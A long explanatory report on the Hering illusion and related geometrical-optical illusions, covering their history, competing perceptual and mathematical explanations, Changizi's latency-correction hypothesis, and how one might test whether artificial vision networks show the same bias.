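# The Hering illusion in people and in vision networks

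## What is the Hering illusion, and what would it mean for a network to have it?

The Hering illusion makes two straight, parallel lines look bowed outward when they lie over a fan of lines radiating from a point between them. It is one of the geometrical-optical illusions, simple drawings in which nearby lines cause people to misjudge a length, an angle or a shape. Physiologists and psychologists have disagreed about its cause since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have tested whether artificial neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples, make the same error when shown drawings of this kind. The results bear on how far a system trained on images comes to process them as people do.

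### The figure and what people see

You can draw the Hering illusion with a ruler, a pen and a sheet of paper, as Goriely (2025) explained in *The Deceived Brain*, a public lecture on the mathematics of illusions. You lay the ruler across the page and draw a thick line along each edge. Then you put a dot halfway between the two lines, at the middle of their length, and draw thin straight lines outward from the dot so that they cross both thick ones.

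The thick lines are the target lines, which people judge, and the thin lines are the spokes. Once there are enough spokes, the target lines seem to bend, though they are still straight. They look farthest apart level with the dot and closer together toward their ends, like the sides of a barrel.

People who are certain that the lines are straight still see them as curved, as the entry on the *Hering Illusion* in the Illusions Index, an online catalogue, points out. Visitors to that page can hide the spokes by moving the cursor over the picture, which lets them compare the target lines with and without the spokes. The lines also look bowed when the whole drawing is rotated by 90 degrees, so the illusion does not depend on the target lines being vertical. It also works with only one target line. In *Geometrical illusions are not always where you think they are*, Ninio (2014) drew a single long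 line across the bundle of spokes, and that line looks curved too.

How curved the lines appear varies from person to person, and researchers usually measure this by nullification. The observer adjusts physically curved target lines until they look straight. The curvature that remains, with its sign reversed, measures the illusion. Vaughn and Eagleman (2013), in *Spatial warping by oriented line detectors can counteract neural delays*, had people do this with two arrow keys, starting each trial from a randomly chosen curvature.

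Ehm and Wackermann (2012), in *Modeling geometric-optical illusions*, used a variant of the method on six backgrounds made of curved lines. Nine observers scrolled through 21 versions of a red line, each bent by a different amount, and picked the one that looked straightest. The set never included a perfectly straight line. All 324 choices fell on the side that the theory predicted, although some people needed a much larger correction than others. An error with a consistent direction like this is a signed bias, whereas a careless observer's errors would scatter on both sides of the right answer.

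### The Wundt, Orbison and Zöllner figures

The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt published the reversed form of the Hering illusion in 1898. In the Wundt figure, the spokes meet at two points, one on each side of the pair of target lines, and the lines look pinched together in the middle.

In both drawings, a target line appears to bow away from the point where the spokes meet. The lines seem to bulge apart in the Hering figure, where the spokes meet between them, and to bend toward each other in the Wundt figure, where the spokes meet beyond them. When Goriely laid both sets of spokes over the same two lines, the distortion vanished, which suggests that the two effects are about equal in size and simply add. This pattern doesn't explain why people see the distortion, but many accounts begin with angle expansion, a tendency to see acute angles as wider than they are.

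The Orbison figures, which the American psychologist William Orbison described in 1939, replace the target lines with a square or a circle. The shape is drawn over spokes or concentric rings and no longer looks quite square or round. Over rings, the sides of a square seem to bend inward. This pattern has no spokes meeting at a point, but Ehm and Wackermann's rule of thumb still works: a line seems to bend the opposite way from the curves that cross it. The rings arch upward across the top side of the square, so that side appears to sag.

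They grouped these as illusions of "Hering type", in which a straight target line looks curved because of an array of lines that cross it but not one another. The distortion arises locally, near the crossings, so it persists in variants with parts of the background missing. Some flat patterns with no hint of depth also make a straight line look curved.

The Zöllner figure is related to the Hering figure. It has several long parallel lines, each crossed by a row of short slanted strokes, and the slant flips from one long line to the next. Thiéry, in *Ueber geometrisch-optische Täuschungen*, a survey from the 1890s, gave the angle between stroke and line as 30 or 50 degrees. Neighbouring long lines then seem to spread apart in the direction in which their strokes converge. The lines look tilted but still straight, so Ehm and Wackermann could not fit them into their model of bowing. The two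 figures are still similar. All the strokes on one of Zöllner's lines have the same slant, and the whole line appears to tilt. The spokes of a Hering figure cross the target line at an angle that changes steadily along its length, and a tilt that changes along a line amounts to a curve.

Orientation on the page matters more here. Zöllner reported in *Ueber eine neue Art von Pseudoskopie* that the effect was strongest when the long lines lay at about 45 degrees to the line joining the observer's eyes, and weakest when they were parallel or perpendicular to it.

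### Who found it

The German physiologist Ewald Hering (1834–1918) published his figure in 1861 in *Beiträge zur Physiologie, 1. Zur Lehre vom Ortsinne der Netzhaut*, an 80-page book on how the retina gives a sense of place. He was not the first to notice that crossing lines can make a straight line look bent.

Johann Joseph Oppel, a schoolteacher in Frankfurt, had described a very similar illusion six years earlier, in the 1855 article where he coined the term "geometrical-optical illusions". *Johann Joseph Oppel (1855) on Geometrical–Optical Illusions* (Wade, Todorović and colleagues, 2017) translates the article from the annual report of the local physics club. Oppel set two wide angles, each at least 135 degrees, opposite each other and drew two parallel lines across them near their tips. The parallels looked farther apart in the middle than at the ends. His figure is nearly a Hering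 figure with four spokes. Oppel credited the underlying observation to a colleague, a Dr Poppe.

He also replaced the straight line with one bent to an angle of about 177 degrees, and found that it looked straight. This was in effect nullification, though he didn't call it that. His demonstrations gave the same result in white on black as in black on white, so he concluded that the illusion could not be caused by glare spreading from bright areas into dark ones.

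Johann Karl Friedrich Zöllner, an astrophysicist, published his own figure in 1860. He wrote that he had noticed the effect by chance on a pattern meant for printing cloth. Goriely treats as a myth the story that Zöllner discovered it among the textile patterns of his father's factory. The father's factory may well be a myth, but the textile pattern comes from Zöllner's own account. Thiéry traced the same effect back to the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who described rings engraved with a feather pattern. The rings seemed to widen on one side and narrow on the other, but felt even to the touch.

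The names of these figures are therefore a rough guide to their history. Ninio warned that wrong attributions are common in the field, and they still occur. For example, *Geometrical Optical Illusion via Sub-Riemannian Geodesics in the Roto-Translation Group* (2020) labels the square on concentric rings the "Ehm–Wackermann illusion", although Ehm and Wackermann had credited it to earlier authors.

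### From the eye to the cortex

Nearly every account of the bowing draws on how cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond to lines. V1 processes signals from the eyes, and many of its cells are orientation-selective, meaning that each responds best to an edge or bar at a particular angle within a small patch of the visual field. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described such cells in the cat in 1959. Where a spoke crosses a target line, the two excite cells with different preferred angles in almost the same patch. If these cells influence one another, the line's apparent direction could shift.

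The other fact is that the brain needs roughly 100 milliseconds to turn the retina's signals into something a person sees. A cyclist moving at five metres a second covers half a metre in that time. According to the perceiving-the-present hypothesis, vision offsets this delay by showing the scene as it will look about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, and the bowed lines are a by-product.

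### What a network is, and how anyone could tell

A convolutional network is a program that processes images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a given angle, wherever it appears in the image. The responses form a new set of images, which the next layer filters in turn, and so on through many layers.

This resembles the arrangement in V1, and vision scientists have long built models out of similar filters. *A neuro-mathematical model for geometrical optical illusions* (2016) passes the Hering figure through filters tuned to 32 orientations and computes a pair of bowed lines from their responses. As *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018) explains, the designers of a vision model choose its filters to match data from neurons or human observers, whereas a convolutional network learns its filters by training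 on a practical task, such as recognising objects or removing noise from photographs. Nobody builds the illusion into the network, so finding it there would be informative.

Testing for the illusion takes some work because a network that sorts photographs into categories outputs only a category, not whether a line looks bent. Researchers can train a decoder, a small second model that reads one property from the network's internal activity. For the Hering figure, that property might be the orientation of the target line at a given spot. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running classic psychological experiments on networks, includes decoders for size and length. One of them estimates the size of the central circle in the Ebbinghaus illusion. People see this circle as smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do. Researchers can then compare the decoder's errors with people's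 errors.

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words, so a researcher can ask one directly, without a decoder, whether the target lines are straight. But its training data can include articles that show and explain the Hering figure, and the model could use that text, not just the image, to give the correct answer or describe the usual human error.

Most illusion figures are also out-of-distribution for the networks that researchers test, meaning they are unlike the training data. A few thin black lines on a white page have little in common with a photograph of a dog. The network still produces an output, as it does for any image of the right size, but that output may be erratic, or it may be consistently biased in one direction for reasons that have no counterpart in human vision.

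In this report, a network has the Hering illusion if its answers or internal activity are biased in the same direction as human perception. The bias should be outward over the spokes of a Hering figure, inward over those of a Wundt figure, and close to zero in a control image with the spokes removed or scrambled. A network that reports a bend in all three drawings has some difficulty with lines other than this illusion.

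Suppose that a network and a group of people do err alike. There are four ways to read the match:

1. The same mechanism is at work in both. Units tuned to different orientations interact in the network much as cells do in the visual cortex, and this interaction bends the line.

2. The mechanisms differ, but the same image statistics shaped them. Natural scenes contain some angles and arrangements of lines more often than others, and two quite different systems that adapt to those regularities may end up with the same error. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed an explanation along these lines for illusions of brightness and colour, while cautioning that the responses of networks can differ significantly from those of people.

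3. The network has learned about a famous figure. It links the drawing with the description that usually accompanies it, and its answer reflects the description.

4. The network is unreliable on strange input. Line drawings lie so far from its training data that its errors reveal little about how it handles ordinary images, and on this figure they happen to point the same way as the human ones.

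## Why would spokes bend a straight line?

The usual answer starts with angle expansion, in which acute angles look wider than they are. Wundt called this a "regression to right angles", according to Ninio, because a widened acute angle is closer to 90 degrees. Nearly every spoke in a Hering figure crosses the target line at an acute angle. If each crossing makes the line look slightly tilted, the tilts could add up to a curve.

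### How small tilts add up to a bow

When the figure is turned so that the target lines are horizontal, the spokes meet directly below the middle of the upper line. A spoke that crosses this line to the right of its middle runs up and to the right, so the upper part of the spoke forms an acute angle with the stretch of line to the right of the crossing. For that angle to look wider while the spoke stays where it is, the line must seem to turn clockwise, sloping down to the right.

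The left half is a mirror image, so the line there seems to slope down to the left. At the middle, the spoke is perpendicular to the line, so there is no acute angle to widen and the line does not seem to tilt.

From left to right, the upper target line climbs, levels off in the middle and comes down again. This makes a shallow arch, with its top farther from the meeting point of the spokes than its ends. The lower target line forms the same arch upside down, so the two lines bulge apart. In a Wundt figure, the spokes meet on the other side of each line, and the arches point inward.

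This explanation also needs the assumption that the visual system joins the pieces of a line into a continuous one. Kirsch and Kunde (2024) noted in *An attentional approach to geometrical illusions* that if each piece of a line in the Zöllner figure simply turned about its own crossing, people would see a row of broken fragments. The same applies to the Hering figure, where each piece turns by a different amount.

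### Why an acute angle might look wider

Researchers have proposed several causes of the angle expansion that people see. One is lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells suppress their neighbours. Blakemore, Carpenter and Georgeson (1970), in *Lateral Inhibition between Orientation Detectors in the Human Visual System*, applied the idea to cells tuned to different angles.

Each of these cells responds to a range of angles around its preferred angle. A horizontal line on its own most strongly excites cells that prefer 0 degrees, and it excites cells that prefer +10 and −10 degrees less strongly but equally. The activity is centred on 0 degrees, so the line looks horizontal. Adding a spoke at 20 degrees excites cells that prefer angles near 20 degrees, and these suppress cells with similar preferences. Cells that prefer +10 degrees lose more activity than cells that prefer −10 degrees,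 because +10 is closer to the spoke's angle. The remaining activity for the line is now centred slightly below 0 degrees, so the line seems to turn away from the spoke.

If this is right, the effect should fade at wide angles, where the line and the spoke excite cells with little in common. A demonstration by Bondarko and Chikhman (2023) in *Shape deformation in optical illusions* fits this prediction. They attribute the Hering illusion to the tilt illusion, in which a differently oriented surround shifts the perceived orientation of a line or grating, and they put the relevant angles at 15 to 45 degrees. When they squeezed a Hering figure with horizontal target lines to half its width, the spokes crossed the lines more steeply and the bowing disappeared.

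Acute angles don't always look wider, however. Kitaoka and Ishihara (2000), in *Three elemental illusions determine the Zollner illusion*, found that acute angles between about 36 and 83 degrees seem to shrink in one form of the Zöllner figure. This happened only with a single target line and long crossing lines. Short crossing lines gave no illusion or a slight expansion. A Hering figure with one target line also has long crossing lines, and many of them cross it at angles in this range, yet people still see the line bow outward. Either the shallower crossings near the ends outweigh the steeper ones, or a result measured with parallel crossing lines does not apply to lines that fan out from a point.

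Another kind of explanation draws on the scenes people normally look at. Many pairs of real edges, slanted differently in depth, can produce the same angle on the retina. A table's square corner seen from one side, for example, projects to an acute angle. Vaughn and Eagleman credit Nundy and colleagues (2000) and Howe and Purves (2005) with the idea that people misjudge angles because of how they infer three-dimensional angles from flat projections. Howe and Purves used range images, which record the distance to each point in a scene as well as its appearance, to derive the probabilities of the different real-world sources of a projected line or angle. They argued that these probabilities predict people's errors with acute and obtuse angles, and with the tilt, Zöllner and Hering illusions.

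This account is compatible with lateral inhibition. The statistics of scenes would explain why the visual cortex has the bias, and inhibition would be the mechanism that produces it. The statistical account also gives some reason to expect a similar bias in a network that learns from photographs, even if it has no inhibitory cells.

### Attention as a cause

Kirsch and Kunde proposed that the parts of a drawing that attract attention make other parts look farther away from them. Each visual cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. When someone attends to a place, nearby receptive fields shift toward it, but the rest of the brain still interprets each cell's signal as coming from the cell's old position. A mark beside the attended place now excites cells that used to respond to places farther from it, so the mark looks farther away than it is.

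Good evidence supports a repulsion of this kind. In a typical experiment, dots flash in two diagonally opposite corners of the display just before two vertical lines appear. The lines seem shifted away from the dots. The effect is greatest when the lines appear 100 to 200 milliseconds after the dots, and researchers have still found it with a delay of 1,400 milliseconds.

To explain changes in angle as well as displaced lines, Kirsch and Kunde assume that attending to a long, thin object shifts receptive fields more across the object than along it. Space then seems to stretch at right angles to the object, so any line that crosses it appears rotated toward the perpendicular. Ninio had described much the same geometry without invoking attention, calling the Zöllner illusion "orthogonal expansion", a stretching of the figure at right angles to its slanted strokes. If space stretches by a small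 fraction ε across a spoke, an angle θ between line and spoke widens by about ½ε sin 2θ. The widening is greatest at 45 degrees and vanishes at 0 and 90 degrees.

For the Hering figure, though, Kirsch and Kunde rely mainly on the crowding of the spokes. The spokes are closest together near where they meet, so attention should be more narrowly focused there, and the surrounding space should expand and push the target lines outward. Kirsch and Kunde give the slanted crossings only a limited role, because the slant is smallest toward the middle of the target lines, where the bowing is greatest.

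That objection fails because tilt and displacement are different. The top of an arch is level, and its height comes from the slopes on either side. An explanation based on tilts therefore requires the tilt to be zero exactly where the displacement is greatest. Crowding also can't be necessary for this kind of illusion, since straight lines look curved on backgrounds whose lines don't converge on any point.

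Kirsch and Kunde's better argument is based on an earlier finding that the illusion is just as strong when a row of dots replaces the target line. A dot has no orientation, so this counts against any account that requires two drawn lines to meet at an angle. It is less of a problem for accounts based on orientation-selective cells in general, because a cell with a large enough receptive field would respond to a row of dots much as it does to a line.

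Kirsch and Kunde admit that parts of their account are speculative and that attention is hard to separate from fixed interactions between cells. The clearest test is to change what people attend to without changing the drawing. The Hering illusion has yet to be tested this way. Kirsch and Kunde's own experiments of this kind used other illusions, such as the Ponzo illusion, in which a bar looks longer near the point where two lines converge.

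### The percept as a shortest path

Ehm and Wackermann set the question of cause aside and asked what curve people should see, given that acute angles look wider. They treat the background as a field of directions, so that every point of the page has a direction, including the gaps between the drawn lines. They then consider all the smooth curves that join the two ends of the target line. The curve that people see is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

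J = ∫ (1 + α cos²φ) ds

Here ds is a short step along the curve, and φ is the angle between that step and the background direction at that point. The 1 in the brackets adds up the length of the curve, which is least for a straight line. The other term is a penalty, weighted by α, that is largest when the curve is parallel to the background lines and zero when it crosses them at right angles. The best curve is straight if α is zero, but bends slightly if α is small and positive, because crossing the background more squarely reduces the penalty by more than the extra length adds.

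Ehm and Wackermann compare this to Fermat's principle in optics, by which light bends in a material whose refractive index varies. In their model the "index" is 1 + α cos²φ, so it depends on the direction of travel as well as the position. They also show that, for small α, nearly the same curve is a geodesic, the shortest path and so the counterpart of a straight line, in a curved geometry that the background imposes on the page.

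The model assumes that the background acts only close to the target line, that acute angles expand, and that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. Because it assumes that acute angles expand, it can't explain why they do. It is useful because it turns a general tendency into a specific curve with one unknown number, α.

Their experiment with red lines measured that number. They subtracted the predicted distortion from each red line, using values of α from −0.11 to 0.29 in steps of 0.02. Whichever line looked straight gave an estimate of α. Each person made six choices per background, and the estimates averaged about 0.05.

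The range had 15 positive values and only 6 negative ones, but that imbalance cannot explain why every estimate was positive. People choosing at random would have picked a negative value about 93 times in 324.

The strength of the effect, α, varied between backgrounds. After Ehm and Wackermann allowed for differences between people, the standard deviation of the average estimates across backgrounds was 48% of their mean. Dividing each estimate by a measure of how steeply the predicted curve sloped reduced this to 18%. α tends to be larger on backgrounds where the model already predicts a steeper bend, so it does not behave like a fixed property of an observer.

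The experiment also tests the curve's shape less strongly than its direction, because people could choose only among curves of the predicted shape. Ehm and Wackermann reported that the corrected lines looked straight, but they left a fuller test of the shape to later work.

None of the six backgrounds was a fan of spokes. Three repeated one curve at equal vertical steps, two used a curve stretched by different amounts, and one used concentric arcs. A fan resembles a road or corridor receding into the distance, and some theories attribute the illusion to that impression of depth. But straight lines also look bent on flat patterns. When Ehm and Wackermann rearranged the four quarters of one background, a square drawn over the result looked like a trapezoid. An impression of depth might still change the strength of the Hering illusion, but lines can look bent without it.

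### How large a bow the model gives for spokes

Ehm and Wackermann did not work out the bow for a fan of spokes, but their general formula covers it. Let a be the distance from the target line to the point where the spokes meet, and let x be the distance along the line from its middle. Let y be how far the line seems to shift outward. One term in the general formula depends on how much the background directions swirl around, and it drops out because spokes do not swirl. For small α, this leaves:

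y″ = −2αa³ / (x² + a²)²

The left side is the rate at which the line's slope changes. It is negative all the way along, so the line forms an arch with its top pointing away from the spokes' meeting point. The change is fastest at the middle and falls to a quarter of that rate at x = a, so most of the bending is near the middle. Integrating once, with the line level at its middle, gives the slope:

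y′ = −α [ax / (x² + a²) + arctan(x/a)]

Integrating again, with the ends held in place at a distance L on either side of the middle, gives the shift:

y = α [L arctan(L/a) − x arctan(x/a)]

At the middle, where x is zero, the outward bow is αL arctan(L/a).

Vaughn and Eagleman's display provides realistic dimensions. Their bars were 10.6 degrees of visual angle long and lay 2 degrees from the midline, so L is 5.3 degrees and a is 2 degrees. With α at 0.05, the calculation gives these values:

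| Distance from middle of line | Angle between line and spoke | Apparent tilt of line | Outward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 0° | 0.32° |
| 1° | 63° | 2.5° | 0.30° |
| 2° | 45° | 3.7° | 0.24° |
| 3° | 34° | 4.1° | 0.17° |
| 4° | 27° | 4.3° | 0.10° |
| 5.3° | 21° | 4.4° | 0° |

We can check the formula by rebuilding the bow from the tilts. Taking the average tilt between each pair of neighbouring rows, converting it to a slope, multiplying by the distance between them and summing the results gives a total rise of 0.316 degrees. This agrees with the formula's 0.32, allowing for the coarse steps. If the meeting point moves very far away, the spokes all cross the line at nearly 90 degrees and the formula's bow shrinks to nothing, as it should.

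However, the value of α comes from Ehm and Wackermann's work with curved backgrounds, and nobody measured it on these spokes. The bow is proportional to α, so a value of 0.02 would give a bow of only 0.13 degrees.

Vaughn and Eagleman's procedure gives a rough idea of how large a bow is plausible. They started each trial with bars curved by up to 2 per metre, meaning arcs of a circle with a radius of half a metre or more. At their viewing distance of 0.59 metres, the most curved bars would bow by about 0.29 degrees, slightly less than the calculated 0.32 degrees. Experimenters usually start from curves more extreme than those they expect people to settle on, so 0.05 is probably too high for this figure, though it gives a bow of a believable size.

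The formula also predicts how the illusion changes with the drawing. Moving the lines in to 1 degree from the centre raises the predicted bow to 0.37 degrees, and moving them out to 4 degrees lowers it to 0.24. Squeezing the figure along its target lines to half its width, as Bondarko and Chikhman did, lowers the predicted bow from 0.32 to 0.12 degrees. They saw the bowing vanish, so the model may give too much weight to steep crossings. However, their figure had different proportions, and a small remaining bend would be easy to miss by eye.

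The background enters the model only through cos²φ. Reversing a direction changes the sign of the cosine, and squaring removes the sign, so the model gives the same bow whether the spokes' direction is taken as outward or inward. This is obvious for printed spokes, which have no inward or outward direction, but it matters when moving dots replace them.

### Blurring bends the line the wrong way

The direction of the bow rules out the simplest version of the idea that the illusion arises merely because any imprecise visual system would confuse a line with the spokes that cross it.

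Consider a spoke that crosses the upper target line to the right of the middle. Just right of the crossing, the spoke is slightly above the line. If the system blurs the two together, the resulting dark streak lies between them, so the line appears too high. Just left of the crossing, the spoke is below the line, so the line appears too low. The line therefore seems to slope up to the right, toward the spoke, and the acute angle between them looks narrower than it is.

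On the left half of the figure, the line seems to slope up to the left. Together, the pieces of the line form a shallow dip, with the middle closer to the point where the spokes meet. Blurring therefore bows the target lines inward, whereas people see them bow outward.

The same thing happens if a system averages orientations instead of brightness. If the spokes contributed a tenth of the weight in the system's estimate of the line's direction, the line would dip inward by about 0.2 degrees with the dimensions used above. The human error occurs only if the spokes repel the line, as they do under lateral inhibition. A network that only pools the contents of each image patch should therefore err in the opposite direction.

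Some explanations based on imprecise measurement escape this objection. *A neuro-mathematical model for geometrical optical illusions* describes one by Fermüller and Malm, who attribute these illusions to noise in the visual system's estimates of brightness, position and edge direction. Noise can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on how the visual system computes it, so this kind of explanation can't predict an outward bow without specifying that computation.

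Bondarko and Chikhman studied a figure that does bend lines inward. They put small white squares, arranged much like the lines of a fan, on the black squares of a checkerboard. The straight edges of the board then look bent toward its centre. Three observers adjusted an arc until it matched one of these edges. The bend was greatest, at roughly 1.5 arcminutes (a fortieth of a degree), on a board of nine by nine squares about 2 degrees across. It disappeared when the small white squares merged with the neighbouring white squares of the board.

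They attribute this bend to irradiation, the tendency of a bright shape to look larger than a dark one of the same size. Irradiation probably arises partly in the optics of the eye and partly in early stages of processing. They think the Hering illusion arises later in processing, from interactions between orientation-selective cells in the cortex, so they doubt that a single geometry of visual space could describe all the figures in which straight lines look bent. But Ehm and Wackermann offered their geometry only for illusions of the Hering type.

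### Building the bow from cortical filters

Ehm and Wackermann take their background directions directly from the drawing. In *A neuro-mathematical model for geometrical optical illusions*, Benedetta Franceschiello, Alessandro Sarti and Giovanna Citti aimed to derive the distortion from something closer to the visual cortex.

At each point of the image, their model divides the strength of each oriented filter's response by the total over all 32 angles. The results work like probabilities for the pattern's direction at that point, which the model summarises as an ellipse. Along a clearly drawn line, the ellipse is long and thin and points along the line. Where no direction dominates, it is nearly round.

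The model then treats the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, and uses the inverse of the ellipses to specify how much each patch stretches in each direction. Solving the elasticity equations for small deformations gives a displacement for every point. Moving the points of the drawing by these displacements produces the predicted percept.

The model also correctly bowed the target lines of the Wundt figure inward. It bent the sides of a square over concentric circles toward the centre, and the long lines of the Zöllner figure were no longer parallel. In a drawing with both Hering and Wundt spokes, the lines stayed straight, as they do for people. Ehm and Wackermann's model does not cover that drawing because it applies only to background lines that never cross one another.

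Franceschiello and her colleagues then changed the Hering figure while keeping the model's settings fixed. The computed bow was larger when the target lines were nearer the centre and smaller when they were farther away, which matches the radial formula above. When they replaced the spokes with short segments at random angles, the model left the target lines straight. This control image still has plenty of clutter around the lines, so clutter alone does not bend a line in this model. The angles have to change in an orderly way along the line for the small tilts to add up instead of cancelling.

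These results are not fully independent of human perception. The filters come from physiology, but the elastic sheet does not. Franceschiello and her colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where in the cortex the perceived image takes shape, and they chose the sheet to turn cell responses into a distorted picture. Inverting the ellipses swaps the directions of greater and lesser stretch, so the outward direction of the bow depends on this choice as well as on the filters. They also changed the filter size for some figures, for example using filters twice as large for the square on circles as for the Hering figure.

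Franceschiello, Citti and Sarti later returned to shortest paths with Alexey Mashtakov, in *Geometrical Optical Illusion via Sub-Riemannian Geodesics in the Roto-Translation Group*. Here a path runs through a three-dimensional space, with two dimensions for position on the page and one for orientation. The responses of the simulated cells set the penalty for moving through each part of that space, and the perceived line is the path between two fixed ends with the lowest total penalty. This keeps Ehm and Wackermann's idea of a compromise between competing penalties, but derives the penalties from filter responses instead of an assumed rule about angles.

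The 2016 model has nothing comparable to the 324 estimates of α. Franceschiello and her colleagues judged it by whether the computed lines bent in the direction people report. They left the size of the bend and any comparison with brain imaging to later work.

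## Is the bowing a forecast of the next moment?

In explanations based on angle expansion, the bow is a side effect of how the visual system measures orientation. In 2001, the cognitive scientist Mark Changizi put forward the perceiving-the-present hypothesis, in which the bow is instead a forecast that makes up for the brain's delay of about a tenth of a second.

### From a delay to a bow

*Crystal (Eye) Ball* (2008), a press release from Changizi's university, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, illustrates the problem using the example of a ball that passes one metre away at one metre per second. A viewer who saw only the past would place the ball about 6 degrees behind its true position. Changizi argued that the visual system evolved to correct such errors.

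A drawing does not move, so the hypothesis also has to explain why the visual system would forecast its next moment. Changizi argues that the spokes look like forward motion. When a person moves forward, the images of nearby objects stream outward across the retina from the point ahead. In a 2008 press release from Caltech, where he did the work, Changizi compared this to the view from the starship in *Star Trek* at warp speed. The edges of a road or corridor also converge on the point a walker is heading toward. On this account, the visual system treats the point where the spokes meet as the direction of travel and shows the target lines as they would look from slightly closer. Upright lines on either side of the path should then bow outward at eye level, as a door frame seems to do when someone walks through it.

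In *Latency correction explains the classical geometrical illusions*, Changizi and Widders (2002) applied this reasoning to the Hering and Orbison figures and to five other illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. They also reported experiments that confirmed one general class of the hypothesis's predictions.

The geometry is the same all the way around the direction of travel, so the hypothesis also covers a Hering figure turned on its side or drawn with a single target line. The Wundt figure is harder to explain this way, because its spokes meet at two points and a person can travel in only one direction at a time.

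### Two pillars, ten centimetres closer

Vaughn and Eagleman explain the predicted bow with the example of a driver approaching two pillars of a suspension bridge. From far away, the pillars look like parallel lines. As the driver gets closer, they appear to spread apart at eye level, while their distant tops still look close together.

Some numbers make this easier to check. Suppose that two pillars stand 1 metre either side of a path, 5 metres ahead of a person who walks at 1 metre per second. During a delay of a tenth of a second, the walker moves 0.1 metres closer. The angular separation of the pillars is the angle between the walker's lines of sight to them. For a pair of points at height h above the eye, on pillars a distance d ahead, it is:

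θ = 2 arctan(1 / √(d² + h²))

Lengths are in metres. The square root is the distance from the eye to the point midway between the pillars at that height. The last two columns of the table give the gap between the pillars in a flat image, discussed below.

| Height above the eye | Angle from 5 m | Angle from 4.9 m | Widening | Flat-image gap from 5 m | Flat-image gap from 4.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
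| 0 m | 22.620° | 23.069° | 0.449° | 0.400 | 0.408 |
| 3 m | 19.463° | 19.747° | 0.284° | 0.400 | 0.408 |

The pillars spread by about 0.45 degrees at eye level but by only 0.28 degrees at a height of 3 metres. The higher points are farther away, and the walker approaches them at a slant, so a step of 10 centimetres brings the walker only 8.6 centimetres closer to the point between them.

Calculus gives the same answer. The angle grows at a rate of 2d / [√(d² + h²) × (d² + h² + 1)] radians per metre walked. Multiplying the rate at 5 metres by the 0.1-metre step gives 0.44 degrees at eye level and 0.28 degrees at 3 metres. The first figure is slightly low because the rate increases during the step.

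The two widenings differ by 0.165 degrees, and each pillar accounts for half of this. The forecast therefore shifts each pillar outward by about 0.08 degrees more at eye level than 3 metres above it.

### Why a flat image contains no bow

This bow exists in visual angles but not in a flat picture. In a pinhole camera with a flat image plane, a point's horizontal position in the image is proportional to its sideways distance divided by its distance ahead. Both distances are the same for every point on a pillar, so the pillar's image is a straight vertical line. If the image plane is one unit from the pinhole, the gap between the pillars is 2/5 before the step and 2/4.9 after it at every height, so the step enlarges the picture by 2 per cent and the pillars stay straight.

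The retina is curved, so visual angles describe its input better than positions on a flat plane do. *Retinal optic flow during natural locomotion* (Matthis, Muller and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a spherical pinhole camera to model the images on walkers' retinas. Ordinary video comes from a flat sensor, usually behind a lens that keeps straight edges nearly straight.

In footage from a camera moving forward, the two pillars spread by the same amount at every height, so a network that perfectly predicted the next video frame would leave the target lines straight. If a network trained to predict video did bow them, learning to forecast forward motion would not explain why, unless the footage came from wide-angle lenses that bend straight edges. If the network left them straight, that would not count against the hypothesis in people, because their eyes receive a different projection.

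The same geometry is a problem for the forecast explanation in people. A curved image and a flat one differ noticeably only over wide angles. The upper points on the pillars are 31 degrees above eye level, but the bars in Vaughn and Eagleman's display reached only 5.3 degrees above and below the centre, at 2 degrees on either side. If real pillars filled those same angles and the observer moved 2 per cent closer, as in the example, each pillar would shift outward by about 0.04 degrees. Its middle would shift only about 0.0005 degrees more than its ends.

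Nobody could notice a bow that small. In *Geometric-optical illusions at isoluminance*, Hamburger, Hansen and Gegenfurtner (2007) had people correct the Hering illusion in steps of 0.035 degrees, about 70 times the size of this bow. Even if the observer covered a fifth of the distance to the pillars during the delay, the extra bow would be less than 0.01 degrees. An accurate forecast for a figure of this size would therefore be two lines slightly farther apart that still look straight.

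The predicted size of the illusion also depends on the assumed delay. *Perceiving the Present* (Briscoe, 2010), a philosopher's critique of the hypothesis, points out that Changizi assumed 50 milliseconds in 2001 and 100 milliseconds in 2008. With the shorter delay, the pillars in the example spread by only 0.22 degrees at eye level and 0.14 degrees at 3 metres. Briscoe also cites evidence that conscious vision may often take much longer than 100 milliseconds, and asks whether the predicted illusions would then match the size of the real ones.

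A defender could answer that the visual system treats the drawing as a nearby doorway and applies the amount of warping that suits a doorway. This could produce a large enough bow, but the warping would then be a fixed response triggered by the spokes rather than a forecast from the angles that reach the eye. That would be closer to the simple rule that Vaughn and Eagleman later proposed. The response would also need some other trigger for flat patterns, where lines look bent without any hint of a path ahead.

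### More than fifty illusions in one table

Changizi later extended the idea well beyond line drawings. *Perceiving the Present and a Systematization of Illusions* (Changizi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2008) sorted more than 50 kinds of illusion into a table with seven rows and four columns.

The rows are features that tend to mark the part of a scene a walker is heading toward. Things there tend to be small, slow-moving across the retina, high in contrast and far away. They also tend to be near the centre of gaze, near the vanishing point of converging lines, and near the focus of expansion, the point from which optic flow streams outward. The columns are the changes that will be strongest in the next moment for things near the heading: growing, speeding up, losing contrast and getting closer.

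Combining each feature with each change gives 28 classes, and each class is a prediction. For example, something near a vanishing point should look larger than it is, because its image is about to grow. If you draw two equal squares over a spoked wheel, the one nearer the hub looks larger. The Hering illusion belongs to the same class, because the gap between the target lines looks widest at the point where the spokes meet.

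Changizi built the table first and then searched about a century of papers for illusions to fill it. He found that the illusions followed the predicted pattern. Three of the 28 classes had no examples: those linking distance to speed, distance to contrast, and the focus of expansion to contrast.

This table is persuasive only if the illusions go in the predicted direction, and Briscoe disputed eight of the 25 filled classes. One of his examples was the Ebbinghaus illusion, which Changizi and colleagues took as evidence that things with small features look larger. That may explain why small surrounding circles make the central circle look bigger, but not why large ones make it look smaller. Briscoe also cited a 2005 study by Roberts and colleagues, which found that surrounding circles of either size generally make the central one look smaller, and that small circles do so less.

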